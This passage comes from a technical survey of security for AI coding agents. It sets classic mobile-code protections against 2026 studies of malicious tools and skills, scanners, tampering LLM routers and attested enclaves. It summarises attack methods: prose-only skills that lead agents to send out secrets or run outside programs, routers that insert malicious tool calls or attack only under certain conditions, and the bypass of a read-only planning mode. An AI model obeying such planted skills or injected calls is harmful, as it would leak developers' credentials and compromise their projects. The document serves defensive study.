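Once the developer has approved the package, the agent installs it, and a stranger's code runs on the execution machine. The agent then searches the collection of known errors through a server that another company runs. People who build agents call both the package and the search service "tools", and they often use the same word for the text that tells the model how to run the search. An attacker who controls the package can do very different things from one who controls the search service or that text.

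### Programs, services and instructions

The package is a program that runs locally with the developer's rights. A tool server can be one too, because a harness may start it on the developer's machine. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that such a program inherits the agent's access to files. These can include the agent's memory, its reference documents, and the user's passwords and API keys, which people often keep in a file called `.env`. The program usually can't see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent passes them in as input. Older malware often exploited a flaw such as a buffer overflow to run, but an agent starts a malicious tool itself because the tool looks useful for the task.

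In the terms of 1990s mobile-code research, the package is a visiting agent and the execution machine is its host, so the host's protections apply. The host can run the package in a container that holds only the project, cut off its network access and cap its processor time. But the project's tests load the package and run it as part of the same program, so the container protects the rest of the laptop but not the project.

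The error search is a remote service. Its code stays on the company's machines, where the company can change it at any time and nobody outside can inspect it. The developer sees only its answers. The company acts as a foreign host, like American's server in the flight search, except that the agent sends it a query instead of all of its own code and state. The company can keep the query and return false or hostile answers, but it can't open files on the laptop. The developer can reduce the risk by sending as little as possible and having the harness label the answers as untrusted.

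The remaining kind of tool is text that the model reads. The harness puts each tool's name and description in the context so that the model can choose between tools. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, usually called `SKILL.md`, and often some scripts. Suppose the company behind the error search also publishes a skill that explains how to use it. The developer installs it by copying the folder to a place where the agent looks. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), the skill then works inside the agent's existing session, with the agent's shell, files, network access and credentials. The skill's author can list pre-approved tools, but the list is optional and doesn't have to cover everything the skill might use.

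*Beyond Maliciousness* calls an agent a confused deputy when a skill turns it against its user. This is an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority for the outsider's benefit. A skill's instructions are text that acts as code, as discussed earlier, so the protection is to limit what the agent can do after reading them.

| | Local program | Remote service | Description or skill text |
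|---|---|---|---|
| In the test repair | the package | the error search | the search tool's description and the skill |
| Classic role | visiting agent | foreign host | code that the model interprets |
| What an attacker gains | the rights of the account that runs it | the agent's queries and control of the answers | influence over anything the agent may do |
| Main protection | isolation | short queries and untrusted labels on answers | limits on the agent's later actions |

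A single product can be all of these at once. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that the harmful part of a skill can be in its scripts, in its instructions or in its metadata, where it affects which skill the agent picks. A developer who treats the error search only as a remote service would overlook its description, which enters the context before the agent sends any query.

### What a signature covers

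A signature on a tool proves its origin and integrity, but not its safety. Jansen and Karygiannis wrote in 1999 that an author's signature identifies who produced the code without guaranteeing that it works "without fault or error". They compared the early signing schemes to digital shrink wrap, because the maker's usual disclaimers of warranty still applied. They thought signing may deter people from distributing unsafe code but doesn't prevent the code from running. Since users and reviewers can sign code too, the recipient needs to know who signed it and what the signer meant by it.

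A signature on the package in the test repair would rule out tampering between the author and the laptop, but the developer would still know nothing about the author's competence or intentions.

A signature on a skill proves even less, because some of the code that matters doesn't exist yet. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, describe an agent as a function:

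$$\tau = \mathcal{A}(M, U, S, T)$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of actions the agent takes, $M$ is the model, $U$ is the user's request, $S$ is the skill and $T$ is the set of available tools. Signing or scanning the skill covers only $S$, but any harm occurs in $\tau$, which also depends on $M$, $U$ and $T$. Two developers could install the same signed skill and their agents could write different scripts, neither of which existed when the author signed the skill. Proof-carrying code has the same limit because it also needs a finished program.

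### Skills with no harmful code of their own

Liu and colleagues tested how far this gap extends. They wrote 12 skills that contained no program code. Each skill described a harmful step as a routine company procedure and left the agent to write the code for it. Six were designed to make the agent send secrets from the machine to an outside server, and six to make it download a program from an outside server and run it. The team combined each skill with 50 ordinary programming tasks, for 600 test cases, and ran these on three harnesses with three models each. They counted an attack as successful only if the secrets reached the server or the program ran.

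| Model and attack | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, secrets sent | 65.0% | 43.7% | 77.7% |
| GLM-5, secrets sent | 56.7% | 37.7% | 63.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, secrets sent | 28.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, outside program run | 39.7% | 5.3% | 46.7% |
| GLM-5, outside program run | 52.3% | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, outside program run | 67.3% | 64.3% | 61.7% |

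In Claude Code, the same six skills caused an outside program to run in 2.7% of cases with GLM-5 and in 64.3% with MiniMax-M2.7, so nobody could have predicted the difference by inspecting the skill files. Sometimes the model recognised the attack and refused. In other cases it contacted the outside server but sent only harmless details, such as the machine's name, because it had misread the instructions or held back the secrets.

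Liu and colleagues conclude that better-aligned models are more vulnerable because they follow official-sounding rules more faithfully, but their data only partly support this. GPT-5.4 mini leaked secrets most often on average, but MiniMax-M2.7, which leaked least often, ran outside programs more than twice as often as either of the other two models. Three models are also too few to establish a trend.

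Two scanners checked the skills before installation. SkillScan searches for suspicious patterns in code and text, and LLM Guard applies a set of trained classifiers. Neither flagged any of the 12 skills written purely in prose. For comparison, the team also scanned skills from two earlier kinds of attack. When the harmful code was in separate scripts, SkillScan flagged 62.0% of the skills and LLM Guard 96.0%. When it was embedded in the instructions, they flagged 91.6% and 99.8%. With only 12 prose skills, the true detection rate for them could still be as high as about 22%, but that is well below the rates for the other attacks.

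When it measured attack rates, the study assumed that someone had already installed the skill, and it ran the tests in containers without the strict outbound firewalls that some companies use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a firewall could stop the generated code, though they expect many individual users to have none. Both kinds of attack depended on contact with an outside server, so a rule restricting network destinations could have blocked them without anyone judging the text.

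As a defence, they suggest that skill authors declare which addresses and files a skill may use. Because an attacker can write a false declaration, a second model would compare it with the skill's instructions, and a person would confirm doubtful cases. The comparison would depend on a model's judgement and happen before the agent had written any code. Enforcing the declared limits while the agent works would protect better, since even a false declaration would then restrict what the attacker's skill could do.

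### Scanning for harmful tools

Scanners have more to examine when the harmful code is part of the tool. Hu and colleagues (not the group that proposed the device-driver mediator) measured how well scanners detect such code. The team defined 13 harmful behaviours. Five affect confidentiality, such as sending files away; four affect integrity, such as deleting records; and four affect availability, such as encrypting files or using up the graphics processor.

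Language models then wrote 100 small tools for each behaviour, and an automatic test ran each tool to confirm that it worked as intended. Safety training didn't stop the models from writing the tools, and with four commercial models each working tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents on average. The team also collected 10,573 real tools from public directories. It inserted harmful functions into 5,727 and kept the other 4,846, from 1,147 code repositories, as a harmless comparison group.

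Six scanners examined the results. The table shows three of the scanners and a combination that raised an alarm if any of the six did. The percentages are averages worked out from the study's figures for each behaviour and type of tool.

| Scanner | Harmful tools caught, written from scratch | Harmful tools caught, hidden in real tools | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
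| Bandit, which looks for insecure patterns in Python code | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner, which has a language model read the tool | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| All six combined | 74% | 92% | 66% |

Hu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 81.4% for the combination. Calling every item harmful would have scored 86%, because 7,027 of the 8,174 test items were harmful. The higher catch rate for tools hidden in real code is also partly misleading, because many of the real tools set off alarms before anyone had tampered with them. The team examined 200 of the supposedly harmless tools that the combination had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

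Among the tools written from scratch, the combination missed 85% of those that hijack the graphics processor, 76% of those that encrypt files and 67% of those that quietly copy the agent's data into a local file. A host could limit much of this damage without recognising the tool as harmful, by capping processor use and blocking access to files the tool doesn't need. The study created its own harmful tools with invented data, so its catch rates may not carry over to real attackers, whose tools may be cruder or better hidden.

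*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for skill files that is designed to keep false alarms low. The gate intercepts a skill before it reaches the agent and compares its text with 530 patterns, such as a command that decodes hidden data and runs it. If nothing matches, the gate passes the file as safe by default. If something matches, a language model reads the passages around the matches and rates the file as safe, suspicious or malicious.

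In a test on 1,500 real, harmless skills and 150 harmful ones that researchers had written by hand, the gate caught 76.9% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, averaged over three runs. ClawVet, an older scanner that relies on fixed patterns, caught 89.3% but flagged half of the harmless skills. The new gate added about 0.8 seconds per skill on average.

The patterns alone caught 135 of the 150 harmful skills, so the other 15 passed without the model seeing them. The model then cleared about 20 of the 135. When the team had the model read every file in full, the gate caught 80.4%, with slightly more false alarms and three times as many model calls. The number of false alarms varied from 7 to 24 between runs because the model doesn't always give the same answer.

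The test assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the gate and hasn't seen its patterns. This assumption favors the gate, since Yang and colleagues have published the patterns. A harmful skill written purely in prose might match none of them and pass by default, but nobody has run the skills from Liu and colleagues' study through this gate.

How useful a scanner is also depends on how common harmful skills are. If a fraction $p$ of skills are harmful, the scanner catches a fraction $r$ of those and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, the chance that an alarm is correct is

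$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Estimates of $p$ vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 of them, or 0.16%, as malicious from their behaviour. An earlier static study of 31,132 skills, cited in *Beyond Maliciousness*, found signs of malicious intent in about 5%. *SKILLLITE* also cites a March 2026 Cisco report that a campaign called ClawHavoc had planted more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the total, in ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.16% counts only confirmed cases and may be too low, while the 20% describes one registry during an attack.

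With the gate's measured rates, an alarm would be correct about 94% of the time at $p = 20\%$ but only about 10% at $p = 0.16\%$. In the second case, a person would have to check roughly 1,200 alarms to find 121 harmful skills, and the gate would miss another 36. Scanning is still worthwhile for a registry with staff to check the alarms. For a single developer, an alarm on a skill from a clean registry would usually be false, and the absence of an alarm would prove little.

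Newer work tries to learn more from the files. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) analyses a skill's text and code together to determine what the skill may induce an agent to do. *Beyond Maliciousness* examines what a skill could reach, whatever its author intends. The developer can restrict a skill's reach if it is broad, though broad reach isn't evidence of malice.

### What agents could copy from web browsers

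Browsers have dealt with third-party code for much longer than agents have. Web pages often load scripts that their owners didn't write, for example to show ads or count visitors. Christodorescu and colleagues list four browser protections for such pages: integrity hashes, content security policy, frame isolation and the same-origin policy. The obstacles they see to applying these to agents (unclear provenance, no boundary inside the model and no site owner) affect some of the protections much more than others.

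Integrity hashes would be the easiest browser defense to copy. A page's author records a script's hash, and the browser refuses to run the script if the fetched copy doesn't match. A harness could do the same for packages, skill folders and tool descriptions. It would need a list of hashes that the agent can't edit and a person to review each new version before its hash is added. This would stop an update from silently changing a skill, a risk that *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out. It would not help with code behind a remote service, which the harness never receives, or with code the model writes after reading an approved skill.

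A content security policy is a list that a website sends with a page, naming the sources from which the page may load scripts. It can also restrict the addresses those scripts may connect to. An equivalent list for an agent would name the packages, skills and tool servers the agent may use and the addresses it may contact. It would have to name individual skills, because a rule allowing everything on ClawHub would have let in the planted ones.

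Such a list has to be enforced below the shell, by the execution machine's network. A browser handles every request that a page makes, but a coding agent can start a program that opens its own connection. No sensible list would have included the outside servers in Liu and colleagues' tests, but a real attacker might instead use a permitted site where anyone can post. In a company, whoever manages the agents could write the list, as a site owner does for a website. A developer who works alone would have to write it and would be tempted to add whatever the agent asked for.

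Frame isolation lets a web page put third-party content in an iframe, a separate page embedded in it, and restrict what that content can do. Containers already provide this for local programs. The equivalent for text is a separate model session with its own context and few rights. In the test repair, such a session could read the company's skill, query the error search and return one entry from a fixed list of known errors. Its interface would have to be narrow enough that its answer couldn't carry new instructions into the main context. But if the skill is meant to guide the repair itself, the session needs the project's files and has to return a patch, which the developer must treat as untrusted code.

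The same-origin policy is the hardest to copy. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, and a script from one origin normally can't read another origin's data. A harness could partly copy the policy for programs and services by giving each tool its own folder and key, so that the error search never holds a credential that works anywhere else. Setting up separate accounts and keys for every tool takes effort but no new technology.

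A model's context has no boundary like the one browsers enforce between origins. When a site owner includes a script directly in a page, it runs with the page's own origin and can read everything on the page, so owners put scripts they distrust in frames. A skill in the agent's context is like a directly included script, because the model reads it together with the developer's request and the project's code. Labels can record where text came from and restrict what the agent does next, but they can't stop one part of the context from influencing how the model uses another. Separating origins would therefore require separate sessions, and a skill meant to change how the agent works on the whole project would lose much of its value in its own session.

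## When the machine or service that runs the agent is untrusted

The developer in the test repair controls the laptop, but not the router, the model provider's machines or the rented container in which the agent's commands may run. Limits on tools and labels on text don't help on a machine whose owner can ignore them. The developer is in the same position as the customer who sent an agent to American's server. This is the harder of the two classic problems, because an agent can usually detect harm from its host but not prevent it.

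### What a hostile host can fake, stop or read

In 1996, Farmer and colleagues listed the guarantees a sender would want and explained why a hostile host can defeat each one. They had in mind the general case, in which competitors own the hosts. A large organisation that controls all its machines, such as the US Department of Defense, might do better.

The sender can't guarantee correct execution because an agent is only data until an interpreter runs it, and nothing in the data can force the interpreter to run the program correctly. Testing the host with agents whose results are already known is unreliable, because a dishonest host would probably cheat only in rare, important cases, and ordinary software testing misses many faults even when nobody has tried to hide them.

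Completion can't be guaranteed because the host can stop the agent at any time, refuse to send it on, or send it to the wrong place. Cryptography can't force the host to run the agent or forward it correctly. It can only stop anyone from convincing the customer that the agent visited a server it never reached.

Every host must be able to read the agent's code to run it, so the code can't be kept secret from hosts and encrypting it seems pointless. The same goes for data the agent needs during the trip. Only results that the agent won't read again before it gets home, like the fares in the earlier example, can travel encrypted.

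An agent can't keep a key secret from its host, because the host can copy any key that the agent can use. Encrypting the key doesn't help, because the host would need a master key to unlock it. If the sender trusts a host with a master key, the host might as well open the secure connection itself, and the agent doesn't need to carry a key. Farmer and colleagues therefore expected the flight-search agent to reserve a seat but not pay for it. The customer would pay separately, from a computer that holds the key. Without keys, nobody can reliably tell an agent from its clone, because both contain the same signed code and data.

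Two kinds of modern host have this power over a language-model agent: the inference path (here, the router and the model provider) and the machine that runs the agent's code.

| The developer would like | A hostile router or provider can | A hostile execution machine can |
|---|---|---|
| correct execution | run a cheaper model, or change a command before the harness receives it | report that a failing test passed |
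| completion | refuse a request or cut a response short | stop the test run or delete the container |
| secrecy | read the request, the source code and every tool result in the context | read the project's files and whatever the commands print |
| a safe place for a key | copy any key that appears in the context | copy any key that a command uses |

A patch from the test repair is much easier to check than to find, whereas the customer in the flight search had no easy way to check the agent's answer. The developer can copy the patch to the laptop and run the test there in a sandbox, which would expose a container that had falsely reported a pass. But the test would not reveal a back door that the container had added to the patch.

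### Catching a dishonest host afterwards

Jansen and Karygiannis list several ways to protect an agent from its host. Some of them make cheating by the host detectable afterward but don't prevent it.

With execution tracing, each host records which of the agent's statements it executed and every value that came from outside the agent. The host signs a fingerprint of this record and sends it to the owner. If the owner becomes suspicious, the host has to produce the full record, and the owner reruns the agent at home with the recorded values. Suppose the agent reached American with a United fare of $300, American quoted $340, and the agent booked with American. A rerun with those fares would choose United, so the owner would know that American hadn't run the program faithfully, and American couldn't disown the record because it had signed the fingerprint.

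Tracing can't show that the recorded inputs were true. American could run the agent correctly but lie about its own fare. The records can also be long, and nobody looks at them until something seems wrong.

For the test repair, tracing would work better for the execution machine than for the model. The harness can log each command and its output, and the developer can repeat the commands in a clean container. Programs that depend on the time or the network may give different results, but most test runs are repeatable enough. The developer can't repeat the model's work without a copy of the model, and even the provider may get a different answer on a second run if it samples the output at random.

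Another method protects the results that an agent collects on its way. The agent leaves home with a secret key $k_1$. At United, it uses $k_1$ to compute an authentication code, a short value that only someone with the key can produce, for United's fare. Before it moves on, it computes the next key with a one-way function $H$, which is easy to compute but not to reverse, and erases the old one:

$$k_2 = H(k_1)$$

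American sees $k_2$ but can't compute $k_1$ from it, so it can't change United's fare without the customer noticing. The customer kept $k_1$ and can recompute every key to check every result. The keys protect a fare from hosts the agent visits later, but not from hosts it visited earlier. If United keeps a copy of $k_1$, it can compute $k_2$ and could rewrite American's fare if the agent passed through United's server again.

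### Computing with a function the host can't read

The 1996 argument about secrecy assumed that a host must be able to read whatever it runs. Research on encrypted functions showed by 1998 that this isn't always so. The method uses an additively homomorphic encryption scheme, which lets anyone combine two encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum without decrypting either. In one such scheme, Paillier encryption, the host multiplies the encrypted numbers:

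$$E(a) \cdot E(b) = E(a+b), \qquad E(a)^x = E(ax)$$

Suppose a host has a number $x$, and the customer wants to know $f(x) = 3x + 2$ without revealing the 3 or the 2.

1. The customer encrypts both numbers and sends $E(3)$ and $E(2)$, but keeps the decryption key at home.
2. The host computes $E(3)^x \cdot E(2) = E(3x) \cdot E(2) = E(3x+2)$.
3. The host returns the result, and the customer decrypts it.

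A toy key makes it possible to follow the arithmetic. If the key's modulus is 35, encrypted numbers are remainders after division by $35^2 = 1225$, and the customer might get $E(3) = 683$ and $E(2) = 222$. A host with $x = 5$ computes

$$683^5 \times 222 \bmod 1225 = 346$$

and the customer's key turns 346 into 17, which is $3 \times 5 + 2$. Anyone can break this key by factoring 35, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

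The host knows that the function has the form $ax + b$, but it doesn't learn $a$ or $b$. The method doesn't force the host to be honest, though. The host could use a false value of $x$ or, because the encryption key is public, encrypt any number and return that. The customer can also find the host's number by solving $3x + 2 = 17$.

Algesheimer, Cachin and colleagues argued in 2001 that if the host, and not just the customer, is to learn any output, the customer needs some trust in a third party. Suppose an agent carries a secret price limit between $1 and $1,024, and the airline's server has to learn whether the agent accepts a fare. The server can save a copy of the agent and run it repeatedly, offering $512, then $256 or $768 depending on the reply, and so on. After ten runs it knows the exact limit, however well the agent hides its code. Something outside the server's control has to stop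 the extra runs. Algesheimer and colleagues proposed an independent service that takes part in the computation without learning what it is about. Tamper-resistant hardware in the host can also prevent extra runs.

A language-model agent runs into this limit at almost every step, because most of its outputs are actions, such as shell commands, that a machine has to read to carry out. Encryption therefore can't hide these commands from the machine that runs them.

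The inference path is different because the router and the provider only have to return text to the harness and don't need to learn any output. A model that worked on encrypted text would therefore in principle fit the $3x+2$ example, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) consider isolated hardware more practical than cryptography for complete systems because programs run on it at close to their normal speed.

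### How often routers misbehave

A router can read every request and response without breaking any encryption. The developer enters the router's address in the harness, the harness opens an encrypted connection to it, and the router decrypts the request and opens its own connection to the provider. Routers can also form chains, in which one reseller buys access from another and the developer knows only the first.

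Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify and 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about the study by Crosley (2026), the team ran a sandboxed coding agent through each router, executed every command that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. The team also sent decoy credentials through the routers, which they could monitor for later use.

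| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a command or package with an attacker's | 1 | 8 |
| Used a decoy credential for Amazon's cloud | 0 | 17 |
| Took money from a decoy cryptocurrency account | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers changed commands. The true figure for this group could be higher, because two of the free routers attacked only under certain conditions. According to Crosley, one did not attack during the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only when the agent was running commands without approval on a Rust or Go project. A developer who tested either router with a few requests would have noticed nothing, as Farmer and colleagues predicted for a host that misbehaves only in unusual cases. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the 2% doesn't describe routers in general.

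Liu and colleagues also set up weakly protected routers as bait. The routers soon carried about 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic, which exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. The users probably did not know their code was passing through these routers, and a hostile router owner could have run commands on their computers.

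Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found less tampering. They tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses. The result doesn't conflict with the earlier one. If 9 in 428 routers tamper with commands, a random group of 20 would include none about 65% of the time:

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{9}{428}\right)^{20} \approx 0.65$$

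Wu and colleagues also chose routers with English websites and ordinary card or PayPal payment, which left out much of the market that Liu and colleagues had studied. Wu and colleagues sent only single questions, which would not have set off an attack that waits for a long session or a running agent.

Wu and colleagues also found that four routers returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off, but none did so when the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. For identical requests, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than the official service did. The team couldn't tell whether the count was false or the routers had added hidden text to the requests. For an agent, hidden text would be more serious than a false bill, because the model might follow instructions that were visible to neither the developer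 nor the harness.

They also compared the routers' answers to factual questions with the official model's answers. They flagged differences for 7 of the 10 routers that charged less than the official price and for 2 of the 10 others. The gap between the groups could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). A flag also doesn't prove that a router swapped the model, since changed settings or stored answers could have the same effect.

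### What tampering does to a coding task

A changed response does harm only if the agent acts on it. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would do so. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running harmful code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing bad packages. Their router replayed recorded sessions on three real software issues and inserted one malicious call per session. Testing every call on every issue gave 1,200 runs per configuration.

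The router inserted the call in four ways. It replaced the whole response, added the call to the end of a genuine response, added it and rewrote the explanation to match, or had a model generate a new response that blended the malicious call into the genuine answer. None of the four agents blocked any of the calls inserted in these ways.

Stricter built-in settings didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but Fu and colleagues found that only the model's instructions enforced this, so the harness carried out a call that the router had inserted. Some agents have a second model review each action, but the review request went through the same router. The study left out settings in which a person approves each command, so its results don't cover a developer who reads every command before it runs.

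The tampering was also hard to notice from the results. With Claude Code and four models, inserting a call lowered the share of solved tasks by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. In the test repair, the test would usually still pass, so the developer would have no reason to look for the extra command.

Fu and colleagues then tried two defences on Claude Code. An allowlist of network addresses and package names stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router had inserted them. A separate reviewing model, reached by a direct connection to its provider, stopped 39% to 64%. Both defences also blocked legitimate work. With Kimi-2.7 Code as the reviewer, more than half of the blocked calls were harmless when the router used its two subtler methods. The direct connection is also a limitation, since many people use a router because they can't get an account with the provider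 or find it too expensive. The experiment covered only three software issues, with one run for each pairing of issue and malicious call.

The allowlist performed much better in Liu and colleagues' own tests, which Crosley reports. It blocked every attack in a synthetic test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. Those attacks all fetched a program from an unlisted address or installed an unlisted package, and an allowlist checks for both. Many of the calls in Fu and colleagues' set, such as an edit that adds a bug, involve no address or package. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker host the harmful program at a permitted address, the allowlist blocked none of the attacks.

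Liu and colleagues would prefer the provider to sign each response, including the model's name, the tool call with its exact inputs, and a random number from the request. The harness would check the signature before running anything. As with the flight search's protected fares, a party in the middle would carry a result that it can't change unnoticed. They knew of no major provider that offered such signatures. Signing would not keep secrets from the router, which reads the request before the provider signs anything.

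Some teams run their own router to avoid relying on someone else's, but they then depend on the quality of its software. In March 2026, attackers released two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. Crosley also describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user redirect a request and receive the team's provider keys.

### Sealing a router in attested hardware

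Farmer and colleagues gave up on checking a remote interpreter because any program that did the checking could itself be false. In a footnote, they made an exception for a sender with some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system, who can make sure that a valid copy of a program is running there. Modern processors can provide such assurance through enclaves, memory regions that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. The hardware also signs evidence of which software an enclave contains, a process called attestation.

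*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a router that runs only the code that handles the text of requests and responses inside an enclave. Accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay outside, on the operator's ordinary machine.

1. The operator publishes the source code of the enclave program. A fixed build procedure turns it into a program image whose fingerprint, called its measurement, goes into a public log.
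2. The developer, or someone the developer trusts, reads the code, builds it again, and stores the measurement $m^*$ if it matches.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the laptop sends the enclave a fresh random number $n$. The hardware signs a statement with the enclave's measurement $m_\rho$, the number $n_\rho$ it received, and the fingerprint $h_\rho$ of the enclave's connection certificate.
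4. The program on the laptop checks the hardware's signature and then the three values. Nothing leaves the laptop until all of them match.
5. The enclave passes the request to the provider and the response to the laptop without changing a byte.

The comparison in the fourth step is

$$m_\rho = m^* \;\land\; n_\rho = n \;\land\; h_\rho = H(\text{certificate})$$

Without the check on the measurement, the operator could run a different program. Without the random number, the operator could replay an old statement. Without the certificate, the operator could show the developer a genuine statement from an enclave but receive the connection on an ordinary machine.

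The operator can't send the text to an address of its own either, because the list of permitted providers is part of the measured program. Liu and colleagues describe four kinds of attack: changing a command, swapping a package, attacking only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. In the tests, all four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS.

The protection adds little time to a model call, which takes about a second. For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same code outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for 2.0 milliseconds. The total added time rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request. Starting a session takes a further 12 milliseconds.

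The developer still has to trust Amazon, because the prototype runs on its Nitro Enclaves. Amazon's hardware and signing keys take the place of the third party in Algesheimer and colleagues' argument. Xie and colleagues also assume that the provider and the model are honest, and they leave out physical attacks and attacks that infer an enclave's secrets from the processor's behaviour. The operator can still refuse service and see the size and timing of each message. An observer of a streamed response can sometimes reconstruct text from the sizes of its encrypted pieces, and AEGIS doesn't disguise those sizes.

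Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to decide whether that program is safe. Xie and colleagues kept the part that needs checking to 851 lines so that a coding agent could review it. When they planted ten faults in a small test version, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. A test with ten planted faults is weak evidence that the agents would find faults hidden by a clever operator. The reviewing agent also needs a connection to its model that doesn't go through the router under review, because the router could otherwise alter the verdict.

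### When the vendor distrusts the user's device

When a company's model and agent run on a customer's phone, the company doesn't control the machine. The phone's owner, or malware on the phone, might copy the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or the agent's private instructions. This is very close to the 1996 problem, with the vendor as the sender and the user's device as the foreign host.

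AgenTEE addresses this with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a processor extension that runs protected virtual machines called realms. The phone's operating system and its hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, still allocate memory and processor time, but they can't read a realm's contents. This removes about 300,000 lines of hypervisor code from the trusted computing base and leaves a monitor of about 27,000 lines.

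The agent, the model and any third-party application each get their own realm, because their vendors may not trust one another either. Each realm starts from a public software image and sends its vendor a signed attestation. The vendor checks the attestation before sending the secret part, such as the model's weights or the agent's code, over an encrypted connection. The realms then exchange data through shared memory that the operating system can't read. The user's requests still pass through the ordinary operating system, so AgenTEE protects the vendors' secrets better than the user's conversation.

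Abdollahi and colleagues timed queries to two simple agents, a chatbot and a travel planner, using two small models. AgenTEE was at most 5.14% slower than ordinary processes on the same device, and in that case the time per query rose from 93.45 to 98.25 seconds. Arm's extension wasn't commercially available in any hardware, so they used a prototype on a cheap development board. They ran the models without a graphics processor because realms couldn't yet use one securely. The percentage may differ on a real phone. The figures are medians of only nine queries, and they cover the agent and the model but not third-party applications.

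Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, as Xie and colleagues do. The exclusion matters more on a phone than in a data centre, because a dishonest owner has the device in hand. The realm hides the model's weights, but the owner has to see its answers. As with the secret price limit, an owner who can ask many questions can learn a good deal about the hidden model, unless something limits the number of questions.

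The secrecy also prevents an honest owner from seeing what the agent is doing inside the realm. The owner would have to control what the agent can reach outside the realm, which is the older problem of protecting a host from a program it can't inspect.

### What attestation leaves open

Suppose the developer rents an attested execution machine, uses AEGIS as the router, and chooses a provider that attests its model. The agent then reads the issue page and finds the comment that recommends a malicious package. The sealed router delivers the stranger's comment to the model unchanged. The model writes the installation command, the router returns it unchanged, and the execution machine runs it correctly. The malicious package is now in the developer's project, even though every attestation is valid.

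The measurement is a fingerprint of the software an enclave started with, so it doesn't cover the comment, which arrived later. The signature on the corrupted `ps` agent was still valid because of the same weakness. AgenTEE's measurement also leaves out some of the code, because the owner sends the agent's private part after the realm has started. Another company that checks the realm learns which public image it started with, but not what the model's private instructions are.

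An enclave doesn't protect the programs inside it from each other. A package that runs in the same enclave as the agent's keys can read them as easily as on an ordinary machine, and the enclave may hide the theft from the cloud company's monitoring. The developer still needs to isolate programs inside the enclave.

Attestation can make other protections dependable on a machine that the developer doesn't own. A harness that labels text and blocks risky calls is of little use on a rented server if the server's owner can quietly switch it off. If the harness runs in an enclave, the developer can use attestation to check that the server is running the intended version before sending it the project. The harness then applies the same rules to the issue comment as it would on the developer's laptop, so if those rules allow the installation on the laptop, they also allow it in the enclave.

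## Choosing protections when several parties are untrusted

In a single test repair, the comment, the package, the search service and the router could all be hostile. The developer has to choose a set of protections, because a protection that works against the package may do nothing about the router. In the table, "applies" means a classic protection works as originally intended against that party, "in part" means it covers only some of the harm, and "fails" means it doesn't address the problem. The last column includes the router and the model provider.

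| Classic protection | Code the model writes | Content the agent reads | Third-party tools and skills | Machine or service that runs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Applies: the author doesn't matter | In part: limits what a misled agent can reach | In part: holds local programs, not remote services | Fails: the host controls the walls |
| Safe interpreter | In part: until the agent needs a shell | In part: leaves fewer harmful actions to choose from | In part: most packages need more than it offers | Fails: the host runs the interpreter |
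| Signed code | Fails: nobody can sign it in advance | Fails: a signed comment can still mislead | In part: reveals changes, not bad intentions | In part: reveals changed code, not false execution |
| State appraisal | Fails: tests an agent's data, not a new program | In part: can test a call's inputs, not free text | In part: can test structured answers, not instructions | In part: catches impossible values, not plausible ones |
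| Path history | Fails: new code has no history | In part: labels block useful actions too | In part: shows the source, not its honesty | In part: names the hosts, not what they did |
| Proof-carrying code | In part: covers precise rules, not a good patch | Fails: a comment isn't a program | In part: covers local programs that come with proofs | Fails: the host can run something else |
| Protected results | Fails: protects false results too | Fails: protects bad advice too | In part: keeps one tool from altering another's answers | In part: reveals a router's changes if the provider signs |
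| Execution tracing | In part: shows the harm afterwards | In part: shows afterwards what the agent read | In part: covers local programs only | In part: can check commands, not the model's work |
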